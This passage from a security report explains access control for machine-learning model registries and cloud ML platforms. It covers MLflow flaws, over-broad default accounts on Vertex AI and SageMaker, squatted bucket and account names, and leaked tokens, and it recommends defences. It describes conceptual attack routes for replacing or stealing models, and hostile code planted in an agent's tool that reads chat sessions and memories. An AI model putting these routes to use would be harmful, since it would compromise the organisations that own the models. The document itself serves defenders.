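An attacker who steals an account with registry-wide rights can upload a hostile version of each model and move the labels so that servers load it. If the account only has rights over one team's models and cannot promote versions, the attacker can still upload a hostile version, but no server will load it. The attacker can still copy the team's eight models, which may be serious enough.

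Access to the whole artifact store cancels the benefit of the narrow role. The attacker can bypass the registry and overwrite the files its entries point to. All 40 servers load the altered files when they next restart, and the registry's logs show nothing unusual. An administrator who looked only at the registry's permissions would think the account could do very little.

In the last row, the attacker uploads a hostile file. When the evaluation job loads it, code in the file uses the job's permissions to promote the file. The attacker would also compromise the same eight models if their servers loaded the "latest" version.

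Administrators can fix the artifact store by matching its permissions to the registry's, for example by giving each team its own storage folder and limiting the training account to that folder. The Hugging Face Hub matches these permissions automatically. A program needs a storage token to reach the storage system directly, and Hugging Face issues one only for a repository that the program's main token can already access.

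The graph's weaknesses are that it treats every edge as equally easy for the attacker to use and leaves out edges that nobody knows about. Software flaws can add such edges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes a missing check in MLflow that let users overwrite each other's model files.

### Immutable versions, hashes and signatures

The attack through the artifact store works because a file can change after approval. A version is immutable if nobody can alter its files once it exists. Many storage systems can enforce this by refusing to overwrite or delete a file for a set period, so an account with write access can add files but cannot replace existing ones during that time.

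Immutability helps only if servers request a fixed version. On the Hugging Face Hub, the identifier of a commit, which is a saved state of a repository, always refers to that same state, whereas a name such as "main" moves from one commit to the next. The forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that the loading software keeps commit identifiers and names separate in its local cache. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, warns about any download from the Hub that does not specify a commit.

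The warning also applies to release tags such as "v1.0.0", because an attacker could serve different files under an existing tag.

A server can also check that a model file is the one the company approved. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The company records the fingerprint when it approves a version. Before loading the model, the server computes the fingerprint again and stops if the two differ. The check has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the weights, custom code and chat templates.

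In the example, this check would reduce the number of models an attacker could replace through the artifact store from 40 to 0. The attacker could still cause an outage, because servers would not load the altered files. The check would not stop an attacker using the account with registry-wide rights, who could add a new version and have the registry record the new file's fingerprint as the correct one. It would also fail if the company kept the fingerprints beside the files in the artifact store, because the attacker could change both.

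A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives the matching public key to every server. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's fingerprint, and a server uses the public key to check that the signature matches the fingerprint. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a hostile file, even with full control of the registry. If the servers in the example accepted only files signed by a reviewer, the account with registry-wide rights could not get a hostile file into production either.

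The benefit of signing a model depends on who has the key. If the training job signs its own output, an attacker who takes over the job can sign a malicious file. The signature should therefore come from the reviewer or the promotion program. It should also cover the model's name and version number, or an attacker could replace the digit classifier with a validly signed fraud detector. An old version with a known weakness keeps its valid signature, so the company also needs a way to withdraw approval.

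Permissions work only while the registry enforces them correctly. Hashes and signatures still work when that enforcement fails, because the inference server checks them. But they do not stop an attacker from copying a model, and a reviewer who unknowingly approves a backdoored model will give it a valid signature.

### Official guidance

The US government's general rule on least privilege is control AC-6 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. It covers both users and the programs acting for them. Optional additions to the control include regularly reviewing privileges and logging the use of powerful ones. Control AC-5 covers separation of duties, the principle behind splitting permission to upload a model from permission to promote it.

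NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general. In August 2025 it proposed overlays that would select and adapt existing controls for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Such overlays could specify what AC-6 means for a training job or an inference server, which each organisation using the catalogue otherwise has to work out for itself.

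The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partner agencies published more specific advice, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. They recommend role-based access control for models, or preferably attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to properties of the account and the object. For example, a rule might let a training job add versions to any model that shares its team label. The agencies also recommend using hashes and signatures to confirm where model files came from and that nobody has altered them.

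### Do narrow roles slow research down?

Researchers may object that fine-grained roles multiply until nobody understands them, and that people end up waiting for permission instead of working. MLflow's developers lend some support to the first objection, saying that granting access to one person and one resource at a time becomes unmanageable as teams grow. They were announcing a feature meant to solve this problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it, but giving ten people access to 40 models one by one does take 400 grants.

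Reusable roles greatly reduce that number. The company with five teams needs 21 roles, with four for each team and one for the administrator. A role that covers all of a team's models also covers any the team adds later. Attribute-based rules can reduce the work further. Databricks' *ABAC GRANT policies* describes policies that an administrator attaches once to a catalog and that apply to every matching object in it, though they cover only certain kinds of object.

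Narrowing roles brings quickly diminishing returns. Replacing one shared training account with five, one per team, reduces the number of models a thief with one stolen account can read from 40 to 8. Giving every model its own account reduces it from 8 to 1, but takes 35 more accounts. Per-team accounts are worth having almost everywhere, but per-model accounts make sense mainly for models whose theft would be very damaging.

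Strict permissions can delay research. Researchers learn from each other's models, and someone who has to request access to each one may stop looking. If an organisation requires approval for every Hugging Face token, an experiment can stall until an administrator responds. Researchers who repeatedly have to wait start sharing credentials or requesting the broadest role available, so the organisation still has to process approvals but loses the protection of least privilege.

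A company can avoid much of this by controlling promotion strictly and read access more loosely. Letting all researchers read the models that are not confidential adds little security risk and avoids many access requests. Hugging Face can automatically add every member of an organisation to a resource group, which works well if their role is "read", but with "write" every new employee could delete the group's models.

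Separating promotion from upload delays releases but barely affects experiments, because researchers can still train and upload as often as they like without approval. A team that releases monthly will hardly notice a day's review, but a team that retrains every hour cannot wait for a person and has to let a program promote its models. That team keeps the benefit of separate accounts but loses the human check, so it depends more on its automatic tests and on the isolation of its inference servers.

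## Access-control failures in registry software

Roles protect a registry only if its software checks them on every request. In 2026, researchers found several places where MLflow did not check them. Each flaw is listed by its CVE number in a public catalogue of software flaws.

Before carrying out a request, a registry should check who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender is allowed to do what they ask (authorisation). MLflow had failures in both checks, as well as a flaw that let attackers send requests from the server. In the table, a route is an address on the server that accepts one kind of request.

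| Flaw | What failed | Affected versions | Fixed in | Attacker needs | Attacker could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2635 | Default administrator password | Databases disagree | Databases disagree | Network access | Read, replace and run |
| CVE-2026-2652 | No login check on some routes | 3.9.0 and earlier | 3.10.0 | Network access | Read job results, add false records and, on some servers, run code |
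| CVE-2026-2734 | No per-model check on search | Up to 3.9.0 | 3.10.0 | Any account | Read metadata |
| CVE-2026-33866 | No permission check on a download route | Up to 3.10.1 | 3.11.0rc0 | Any account | Read model files |
| CVE-2026-2651 | No permission check on an upload route | Up to 3.10.1.dev0 | 3.10.0 | Any account | Replace model files, and run code where they load |
| CVE-2026-64849 | No check on redirected requests | 3.3.0 until 3.15.0 | 3.15.0 | Network access, or an account if logins are on | Read cloud credentials and internal data |

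### A default password

MLflow requires no login until an administrator turns on logins. The server then creates an administrator account with the same username and password on every installation. MLflow publishes both in its documentation and recommends changing the password as soon as possible. If nobody changes it, a stranger can log in with unrestricted access to every model. According to GCVE (2026), a catalogue of software flaws, the stranger can also run code. A weak replacement password may also be guessed quickly, because MLflow does not limit login attempts.

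Security companies disagree about which MLflow versions have this default-credentials flaw. Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package* (2026) lists every version from 2.3.2 onwards as affected and describes the fix as written but not released. Mend's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists only versions before 3.8.0, and Corgea links the fix to a test release of 3.8.0.

Upgrading may not help an existing installation. MLflow uses the default password only when it creates the administrator account, so an existing account should keep its old password after an upgrade until an administrator changes it by hand.

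### Routes that skipped the login

Enabling MLflow's login did not protect the whole server. Safe Security's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) traces the flaw to an unfinished move between two web frameworks, the libraries that route each request to the code that handles it. The developers had moved some routes to the new framework but only partly updated the login code.

For each request to the new framework, the login code looked up which check to apply. It had checks only for MLflow's gateway, which passes requests to language models. When it found no check for a route, it left the request to the old framework. But the old framework did not handle those routes, so the server carried out the request without requiring a login.

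The open routes handled jobs, which are tasks the server runs, and traces, which are records of what an AI application did. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), a stranger could submit and cancel jobs, read their results and insert false traces. Shodan's *CVE-2026-0545* describes a related flaw in the same job routes. If an administrator had enabled job execution and approved at least one job function, an attacker might have been able to run code, depending on what the function did.

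False traces could also undermine the separation of upload from promotion. If a pipeline promotes models based on scores calculated from traces, an attacker without promotion permission could still influence the decision. Safe Security raised this possibility but did not demonstrate it. In its laboratory test, the server rejected a trace because of its format, not because the sender had no login. This confirmed that the route did not require a login, but not that a false trace could get a model promoted.

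CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* reports attacks on this flaw, using data from the security company's network of users. MLflow's developers released the fix on 20 February, and the CVE record appeared on 15 May. CrowdSec saw the first attack on 20 July. Over 17 days it logged 352 attack signals from 129 IP addresses. It classed 79% of the attempts as infrastructure takeover and only 5% as data theft, so most of these attackers probably had little interest in the models.

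An organisation that installed the February release within five months would have avoided all of these attacks. CrowdSec suggests upgrading to 3.11.0 if possible, because GitHub's advisory lists it as the first release confirmed free of the flaw.

CrowdSec considers the flaw worse than having no login at all, because administrators would see a login prompt and believe the server was safe. That seems too strong, since the login still protected the older routes, but an administrator who trusted it might well have put the server on the public internet. The versions of MLflow hosted by Databricks and Microsoft Azure have their own login systems and did not have this flaw.

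*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a similar problem in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway for language models. The login handler accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens meant for other services. It treated any token that was not a valid key as one meant for another service and let the request through, even when the token was meaningless. An attacker could then use any connected tool that the operator had made available to every user.

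Both programs allowed a request when they could not decide which rule applied. Under fail-safe defaults, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, software should refuse access unless it finds a reason to allow it. Had the programs followed this principle, a forgotten check on a new route would have locked out legitimate users, who would soon have complained.

### A second route to the same model

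A role table does not protect an object if an account can reach it through a route that does not check the table. Suppose the account that trains the digit classifier has no permission to use the company's fraud detector. In MLflow 3.9.0, the ordinary route for viewing the detector would deny the account access, but three other routes would not.

A search for model versions returned entries for every model on the server, whatever the user's permissions. NVD's *CVE-2026-2734 Detail* lists names, descriptions, tags and file addresses among the exposed metadata. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026) records another flaw, a download route that skipped the permission check and let users fetch a model's files. A route for uploading large files in parts also let users overwrite each other's files. According to the security company OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), hostile code could then run when someone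 loads a replaced model.

The access that account a really has to model m is the union of what every route allows:

effective(a, m) = ⋃ allowed_r(a, m), over all routes r that reach m.

A strict check on one route does not remove access that another route gives. If the upload route lets every account write to every file, changing the role table will not take that access away.

In the earlier example of the company with 40 models, an attacker who steals one team's training account with the narrow role should be able to read eight models and replace none in production. On MLflow 3.9.0, the download and upload routes would let the attacker read and replace all 40 if MLflow handles file transfers for its users, which it does by default. The inference servers would load the replaced files at their next restart unless they checked fingerprints or signatures first. The attacker could therefore do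 as much damage with the narrow role as with access to the whole artifact store.

An administrator could not have found the problem by studying the permissions, because MLflow's documentation lists those required for 22 operations on registered models and their versions but omits the faulty upload and download routes. Gaps also become more likely as software adds operations. If each of 22 operations had an independent 1% chance of missing its permission check, the chance of at least one gap would be about 20%. Developers can reduce this risk by putting the check in the code that opens the model file, so that every route must pass through it.

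The same kind of omission affected MLflow's gateway. According to Shodan's *CVE-2026-3198*, any logged-in user of version 3.9.0 could list all the gateway's secrets, including keys for outside services. These keys may be worth more to a thief than the models, because they also work outside MLflow.

Severity scores do not reliably show which of these flaws matters most. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) rates the search flaw, which exposes a model's description, at 6.5 out of 10, while OSV rates the download flaw, which exposes the model itself, at 4.3. The difference comes from the scorers' judgments about how much confidential information each flaw reveals. A company that sells access to its models would probably rank the download flaw higher.

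The upload flaw has the highest score of the three, at 9.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0 as affected, even though that development version comes after 3.10.0, the release that supposedly contains the fix. Version 3.11.0 is a safer choice because it is later than both and also fixes the download flaw.

### Requests sent from the registry server

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request on their behalf. A registry server inside a company's network can often contact internal services and the cloud metadata service, so the attack can let someone on the internet reach systems they usually cannot contact directly.

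MLflow supports webhooks, which are messages that a server sends to a chosen address when something happens, such as the creation of a new model version. It also lets users send a test message and shows them the reply. If the message goes to an internal service, the user can read that service's reply.

The developers needed several attempts to restrict where these messages could go. Early versions did not check the address at all, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026). MLflow 3.10.0 rejected private addresses, but it checked only the address the user entered. If the server at that address redirected the message, MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new destination. This flaw is CVE-2026-64849, which MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) scores at 9.3.

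Version 3.15.0 checks the destination of every connection, including redirected ones, but it missed some ways of writing an internal address in IPv6, the newer internet address format. Endor Labs' *MLflow*, which reproduces the developers' advisory, reports that people found four such gaps and that version 3.16.0 closed them in September. Some networks therefore need 3.16.0 to fix the later flaws discussed here, although earlier releases fixed the rest.

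MLflow's optional login component checks permissions for webhooks, so on a default server anyone who could connect could exploit the flaw by sending a test message. If logins were on, an attacker needed a valid account (Rapid7, 2026), but that would not have been much of an obstacle on a server with the default administrator password.

One researcher reported the redirect flaw privately on 12 June, and another described it publicly on 26 June. The CVE record appeared on 17 August, more than seven weeks after the public report. Attackers began exploiting the flaw within hours of the CVE's assignment, according to the security company watchTowr, quoted in Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. They targeted cloud servers and used the metadata service to steal credentials. On 19 August CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and urged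 federal agencies to fix it within two weeks.

Companies use JFrog's Artifactory to store software packages and model files. Attackers also reportedly started exploiting an authentication bypass in it, CVE-2026-82329, within days of the flaw's disclosure (Kovacs, 2026, *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*).

An attacker who has the MLflow server's cloud credentials can bypass MLflow's own roles by contacting the cloud provider directly, and can then do anything the server's account may do. If the account can only read and write the artifact store, the attacker can copy or replace all 40 models in the example. If the account has administrator rights over the company's cloud project, the attacker also gets access to the customer databases and every other system in the project. If the account has no cloud permissions, the stolen credentials are nearly useless,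 although the attacker may still be able to read replies from internal services.

After an earlier flaw, MLflow's developers recommended restricting who can contact the server and limiting its cloud credentials to files related to MLflow (OSV, *GHSA-wp72-7hj9-5265*, 2023). Limiting the credentials protects the rest of the company's cloud but not the models, because a server that transfers files for all five teams needs access to all of those files.

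A company can limit the account's access further by running two MLflow servers. One handles only model files and holds the storage credentials, and the other handles everything else, including webhooks. MLflow offers this arrangement to improve performance under heavy traffic, but it should also keep the storage credentials away from the server that sends webhooks. Users then need to reach both servers, and the administrator has another one to maintain. If the server does not need the metadata service, blocking that service is a simpler protection.

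### How many servers are exposed

Shriki's count is the most informative because she tested whether a stranger could get in. Of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet, 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default administrator key or required no authentication. The percentage covers only public gateways, so it does not show how common weak settings are among the many that companies keep on private networks.

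Other counts measure only whether a server is reachable. Shodan and Censys scan the internet and classify the services that respond. By comparing their results, longform.social estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 servers running Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer, were reachable on 11 May 2026. Some probably belong to hobbyists with nothing valuable to steal, and others may be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Even so, a stranger who can use one of these servers can at least consume its owner's computing power.

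The number of Ollama servers open to the internet may have grown very quickly. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports a 22-fold increase in seven months, which implies a starting point of about 1,100. Some of that increase could come from a wider search or better detection, so it is weak evidence of the true growth rate.

Neither LiteLLM nor Ollama is a model registry, and there seems to be no comparable count for MLflow. CrowdSec suggests that relatively few MLflow servers are exposed, but gives no number. Arghire reports more than 60 million MLflow downloads a month, but downloads are a poor measure of exposure because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many copies never accept outside connections. The attacks show that some registries are reachable, but not whether the number is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

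### Private networks or safer defaults

MLflow's developers have long advised users to keep the server off the public internet. By default, the server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. For production, they recommend a private network connection or a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives every request first and can require a login. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* describes the default settings as safe for local development and leaves users to configure production servers explicitly.

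There are good reasons for this approach. A data scientist who tries MLflow on her laptop is its only user, so a login would get in her way. A company usually has a login system already, and a proxy can use it instead of creating another set of passwords. Restricting network access also gives some protection against undiscovered flaws. It would have kept attackers on the internet from reaching all six flaws in the table, including the one that bypassed MLflow's own login.

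But ordinary deployments often change the safe default. According to MLflow, an administrator typically has to accept connections from other machines when running the server in a container or on Kubernetes. Changing that one setting does not turn on logins, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can use it. Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has also checked which host name each request is addressed to, which protects against attacks through a user's browser but does not establish who sent the request.

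A private network also does little against an attacker who is already inside it. Training jobs run there and install packages from the internet. A hostile package could have used the job's account to exploit the search, download and upload flaws, even if the server was not exposed to the internet. The network boundary would not have separated one team's models from another's.

The people who rely most on default settings are also the least likely to read a security guide. CrowdSec found that 34% of the organisations under attack were small offices, and took this as a sign that many of the servers had been set up for a project. A team with no administrator can hardly be expected to set up a proxy and a private network.

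Some vendors have chosen safer defaults. HPE disables the default administrator in its MLflow product because the password is visible in open-source code (*Defining RBACs on MLflow Experiments*). LiteLLM's developers changed a default that had given every user administrator access when no login was configured.

MLflow could do something similar without adding a login to the laptop version. The server could refuse connections from other machines until the administrator either sets a password or confirms that a proxy handles logins. This would add a step to new deployments and could break automated installations when they upgrade, which is a real drawback for software that so many pipelines use. The change still seems worthwhile because an open server stays open until somebody notices, and the administrator would have to decide only once.

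The private network would still be necessary with safer defaults. Administrators affected by the open job routes had already turned on the login, and only a restriction outside MLflow could have protected them before the fix.

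## Over-broad cloud accounts, exposed storage and leaked tokens

Even if a registry checks every request correctly, an attacker may be able to bypass it and reach the models another way. Training jobs and inference servers run under cloud accounts that have their own permissions. The model files sit in storage that somebody has to name and own, and people share links and tokens that give access to it. Security researchers have found weaknesses in all of these, often in the cloud provider's default settings, which the customer had never reviewed.

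### Accounts that the provider sets up

When a company uses a managed machine learning service, its code runs on the provider's machines. The code needs an identity, and most services supply a default account so that a first job works without any setup. Providers have to set that account's permissions before they know what the job will do, and they have tended to grant broad access.

Vertex AI is Google's managed platform for training and serving models, with its own model registry. (Google's current documentation calls it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.) A customer's data and registry entries belong to the customer's project, Google Cloud's basic unit for grouping resources and permissions. The containers that serve models run in a separate project that Google owns and dedicates to that customer.

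In 2024, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 deployed a hostile model in their own test project to see what it could reach. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* reports that the serving container's account had read-only permissions, but that these covered every model deployed from the project. The account could list what was running on all three Kubernetes clusters that Google used for the project and download the software images of other teams' models. It could also copy those models' files from storage, including adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google had disabled the export of fine-tuned language models, so the hostile model could copy files that their owner could not ordinarily download.

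Serving a model takes much less access. According to Google Cloud, the default account can read the files of the model it serves, and developers should not rely on it having any other access. This is only the minimum, and the damage an attacker could do with the account depends on everything it can access.

Unit 42 found that anyone with permission to create a custom training job could run code as the "Custom Code Service Agent", an account that Google creates and manages. In the customer's project, this account could create, read, change and delete every storage bucket (a named container for files) and use every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The digit classifier's training job only needs to read one set of images and write one model. If the company with 40 models kept MLflow's artifact store in the same project, that job could overwrite all 40 without going through MLflow.

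Google fixed the problems that Unit 42 reported, but later findings suggest the default accounts remained broad. In 2026 Unit 42 got code running in a Vertex AI serving container again, this time through a flaw in the upload software. The container's account had the same name as in 2024 and could still read models from other deployments, including one complete model with its trained weights.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examined Vertex AI's support for Ray, an open-source framework for spreading machine learning work across many computers. Google also attached the training account, the Custom Code Service Agent, to the main machine of each Ray cluster. People with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could open a command line on that machine with full administrator rights and use the account to read and write storage and BigQuery across the project.

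### Default permissions for agents

Vertex AI also runs agents, programs in which a language model can call tools. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deployed an agent with a hostile tool. The agent's default account could list and read every file in the project's storage. Shparaga and Hasson reached the same account by hiding their code in a currency conversion tool, which required only permission to update an existing agent. They could also read the project's chat sessions and the agents' stored memories, though a currency converter needs none of this access.

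A stolen token does not necessarily carry all the permissions of its account. Google Cloud also gives each token a scope, a list of the services it may be used with, so:

usable(token) = permissions(account) ∩ scope(token).

The two teams found opposite mismatches between an account's permissions and its token's scope. The account on the Ray cluster had permission to issue credentials for other accounts, but the token's scope blocked this. The token that Unit 42 took from its agent had a scope that included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the account had no permissions there by default, so the researchers could not read anyone's mail. Customers could not narrow that scope. If an administrator later gave the account access to Drive for an unrelated reason, the scope would not stop someone who stole the token from using that access.

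After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. Google also offers a separate identity for each agent. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent with its own identity starts with access to models and to its own logs, sessions and memories, and an administrator has to grant anything else. Its tokens work only in the environment where the agent runs, so a stolen token fails on another machine. Hostile code inside the agent can still use the tokens, but only with that agent's permissions.

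An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended agent identity for test environments only, but Google has since removed that warning. Customers still have to select the new identity when they create an agent, so it doesn't help teams that accept the default.

Serving containers can also have their own accounts, but Google allows at most 20 custom accounts per project in each region for a given service. So a company that serves 40 models from one project and region can't give each model its own account. If each of the five teams has its own project, each project needs only eight accounts, and a hostile model that still runs under the default account should reach eight models at most. During batch inference, when a model answers a large set of stored requests in one run, Google's own account still handles storage and BigQuery, even if the customer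 has set up a custom account.

### Why full storage access means more than reading files

AWS had similar defaults. *Shadow Roles* (Aqua Security, 2025) reports that SageMaker's quick setup created an execution role that could read and write files in every S3 bucket in the customer's AWS account. The default roles for the data-processing services Glue and EMR also had full access to S3. A notebook or processing job usually needs only the bucket created for it and perhaps one or two others.

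The security company's researchers argue that people underestimate this permission because they think storage holds only data. AWS services also keep their own scripts and templates in S3 and run them later. Someone who can write to every bucket can therefore change what other services do. In the blast-radius graph, each bucket needs a "can change" edge to every service that runs files from it.

Aqua demonstrated this with a malicious model on Hugging Face. The repository included a Python file that SageMaker runs automatically when it loads the model. Under the default role, the code added a backdoor to the scripts in every Glue bucket in the account, which would run with Glue's permissions the next time somebody started a job. Turning off `trust_remote_code` did not stop the attack, because that option controls Hugging Face's library and SageMaker runs the file itself.

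Infrastructure templates are an even better target. Companies use them to create servers, networks and accounts, and usually deploy them with administrator rights. An attacker who altered a template could gain control of the whole AWS account when an administrator deployed it.

AWS narrowed SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup. It also narrowed the Glue and EMR roles, and emailed affected customers telling them to restrict their existing roles. A company that set up SageMaker before these changes and ignored the email may still be running models under the old permissions.

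Software from outside the cloud providers can create over-broad roles too. Ray's setup tool for AWS created a role with full access to S3, and the Ray project had not replied to Aqua when Aqua published its findings. Aqua attributes such roles partly to convenience, since developers want their software to work without asking users to pick the right buckets.

### Storage names that outsiders could claim

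The accounts described so far had too many permissions. Other cases could have happened even if every permission in the customer's project was correct, because the customer's software sent a model to somebody else's storage or fetched one from a name that had a new owner.

No two buckets on Google Cloud can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers. When a developer uploads a model to Vertex AI with Google's Python software development kit (SDK), the SDK first puts the files in a temporary bucket. If the developer didn't choose one, the SDK used to build the bucket's name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

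An outsider could therefore create the bucket first and wait for the developer's model to arrive. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes how the outsider could then replace the model before Vertex AI read it. The outsider needed a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, but no access to the victim's project. In Unit 42's test, Vertex AI read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and an automated program had replaced it a second before that.

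When Vertex AI deployed the replacement, the replacement's code ran in the serving container and obtained the serving account's credentials. Through these credentials, Unit 42 found in 2026 that the account could still read other deployments' models.

The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region, so it mainly affected projects new to Vertex AI there. The hostile code also depended on the pickle format. Safetensors would have kept the code out, but the outsider would still have received a copy of the model and could have substituted different weights. A fingerprint would have revealed the substitution only if the developer had computed it before the upload.

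Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, after testing versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the SDK. Google fixed it in two steps. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name so that outsiders could not predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing ownership check, which protects the upload even if an outsider learns the name. The faulty code ran on customers' computers, so customers have to upgrade to get the fixes. They can also avoid the default name by specifying a bucket they own. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Unit 42 had seen no attackers using the flaw.

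Google had recently dealt with the same mistake in another part of the platform. OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) describes predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. Like the upload flaw, this one let outsiders steal or replace models. It affected versions from 1.21.0 until the fix in 1.133.0. The entry appeared in February, about two weeks before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw. A developer who fixes one predictable name has good reason to search for every other place where the software builds a name from public information.

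### Abandoned account names on Hugging Face

Programs usually refer to a Hugging Face model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. In 2025, Unit 42 found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name. The new owner could then upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and programs that tried to load the original would download the malicious one instead.

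If the organisation deletes its account, those programs stop working at first, and somebody may investigate. The danger is harder to notice when the organisation first transfers its models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the organisation later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect. The programs keep working throughout, so their users have no reason to suspect anything.

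Unit 42 looked for such names in the model catalogues of Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and found that both offered models whose authors no longer had accounts. The researchers registered an abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model that gave them remote access when it ran. Both platforms deployed it. On Vertex AI, the researchers reached a container with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests for the model. They removed the hostile code afterwards.

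They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could register, and several affected models in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data science platform. A company could therefore receive a malicious model without visiting Hugging Face.

Downloading only from well-known publishers protects a company from most hostile uploads, but not from this kind of takeover, in which a stranger inherits a publisher's name without breaking into its account. Checking the name more carefully would not help, because the name is correct.

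Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This reduces the risk on Vertex AI but does not protect programs that load models directly from Hugging Face by name.

A program that requests a particular commit is much safer, because the stranger's new repository would not contain the original commit and the request should fail instead of returning a malicious file. Unit 42 also recommends that companies scan important models and copy them to their own storage. Production servers then do not depend on who owns a name on another service, but the company has to fetch updates itself and set its own storage permissions correctly.

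### Links and tokens that anyone can use

Some leaks happen because someone publishes a credential. In the best-known case involving models, which came to light in 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers had posted a link on GitHub so that others could download image-recognition models from Azure storage. The security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

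The link used an Azure feature called a shared access signature, which includes the permissions in the URL. The researchers needed to let people read one folder, but their link granted full control of everything in the account. Anyone with the link could have replaced the models Microsoft was offering to the public, many of which were in a format that can run code when loaded.

The link was also renewed in 2021 for another 30 years, so it was due to work until 2051. Thirty years is about three million times the default lifetime of MLflow's download links. A long lifetime matters more for this type of link because Azure kept no central list of them, so administrators could not look up which ones existed. Cancelling a link meant replacing the storage account's key, which also broke every other link signed with that key.

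Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it in June 2023, and said the link had exposed no customer data. GitHub's scanning for leaked secrets now also looks for Azure links with excessive permissions or very late expiry dates. However, an administrator can still create a link that grants too much access for too long.

Tokens leak in a similar way when programmers publish code that contains them. In late 2023 the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face and found 1,681 Hugging Face tokens that still worked. Of these, 655 (39%) gave write access as well as read access. 77 tokens gave write access to the repositories of organisations, including the publishers of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three widely used families of language models. An attacker with one of these tokens could have replaced a model that thousands of other companies load.

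Lasso's count is now three years old and covers only tokens that people left in public code. It shows that many leaked tokens had more access than a program needs to download models, but not how common write access is among all tokens. Hugging Face customers can now choose narrower or short-lived tokens. A programmer in a hurry can still create one with broad write access, and an ordinary leaked token works from any computer.

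Google Cloud's newer identities for agents address that last weakness. Google Cloud says that developers cannot create long-lived keys for these identities, and that the identities work only in their intended environment. A stranger would therefore normally be unable to use a token that a developer accidentally published. Customers can turn off the environment restriction for agents that need to share tokens, but Google strongly advises against it.

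### Are broad defaults flaws?

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a model called shared responsibility. The provider protects the machines and software that run the service, and the customer decides which people and programs may use its data. Default accounts are hard to classify under this model because the provider chooses their permissions, but the customer is responsible for the data.

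Shparaga and Hasson reported to Google that low-level users could take over Vertex AI's accounts. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", but it passed the report to its product team. AWS told Aqua Security that SageMaker, Glue and EMR were "operating as expected", but it also narrowed the services' default roles.

The providers have a reasonable case. A service that runs customers' code has to run it under some account, and anybody allowed to supply the code can use that account. The provider can document this and let customers choose a narrower account, as Google does, but it cannot know in advance which files a training job will need. If the default were too narrow, many first jobs would fail with a permission error, and frustrated users might grant full access themselves. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* also acknowledges that its ready-made roles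 often contain more permissions than customers need and explains how to create narrower ones.

This argument is weak because customers can only take responsibility for choices they know they are making. An administrator who lets a colleague view Ray clusters has no obvious reason to think the permission includes administrator rights on a machine. Documentation helps people who read it before deploying something, but they are probably the people who least need a safe default. AWS's change also shows that a narrower default is practical. A role that covers the bucket created during setup lets the first job run, and the customer only has to add a permission when a job needs data from elsewhere.

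It is also hard to see a consistent rule for which cases providers treat as flaws. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) describes a problem in Google's platform for building chatbots. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that a user with basic permissions could add code to a chatbot. The code ran with excessive privileges in an environment shared by every chatbot in the project, and it could overwrite important files. Google patched this between April and June 2026.

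| Service | Attacker starts with | Attacker can reach | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow CX | Basic permissions, including adding code to a chatbot | Every chatbot in the project | Patched it |
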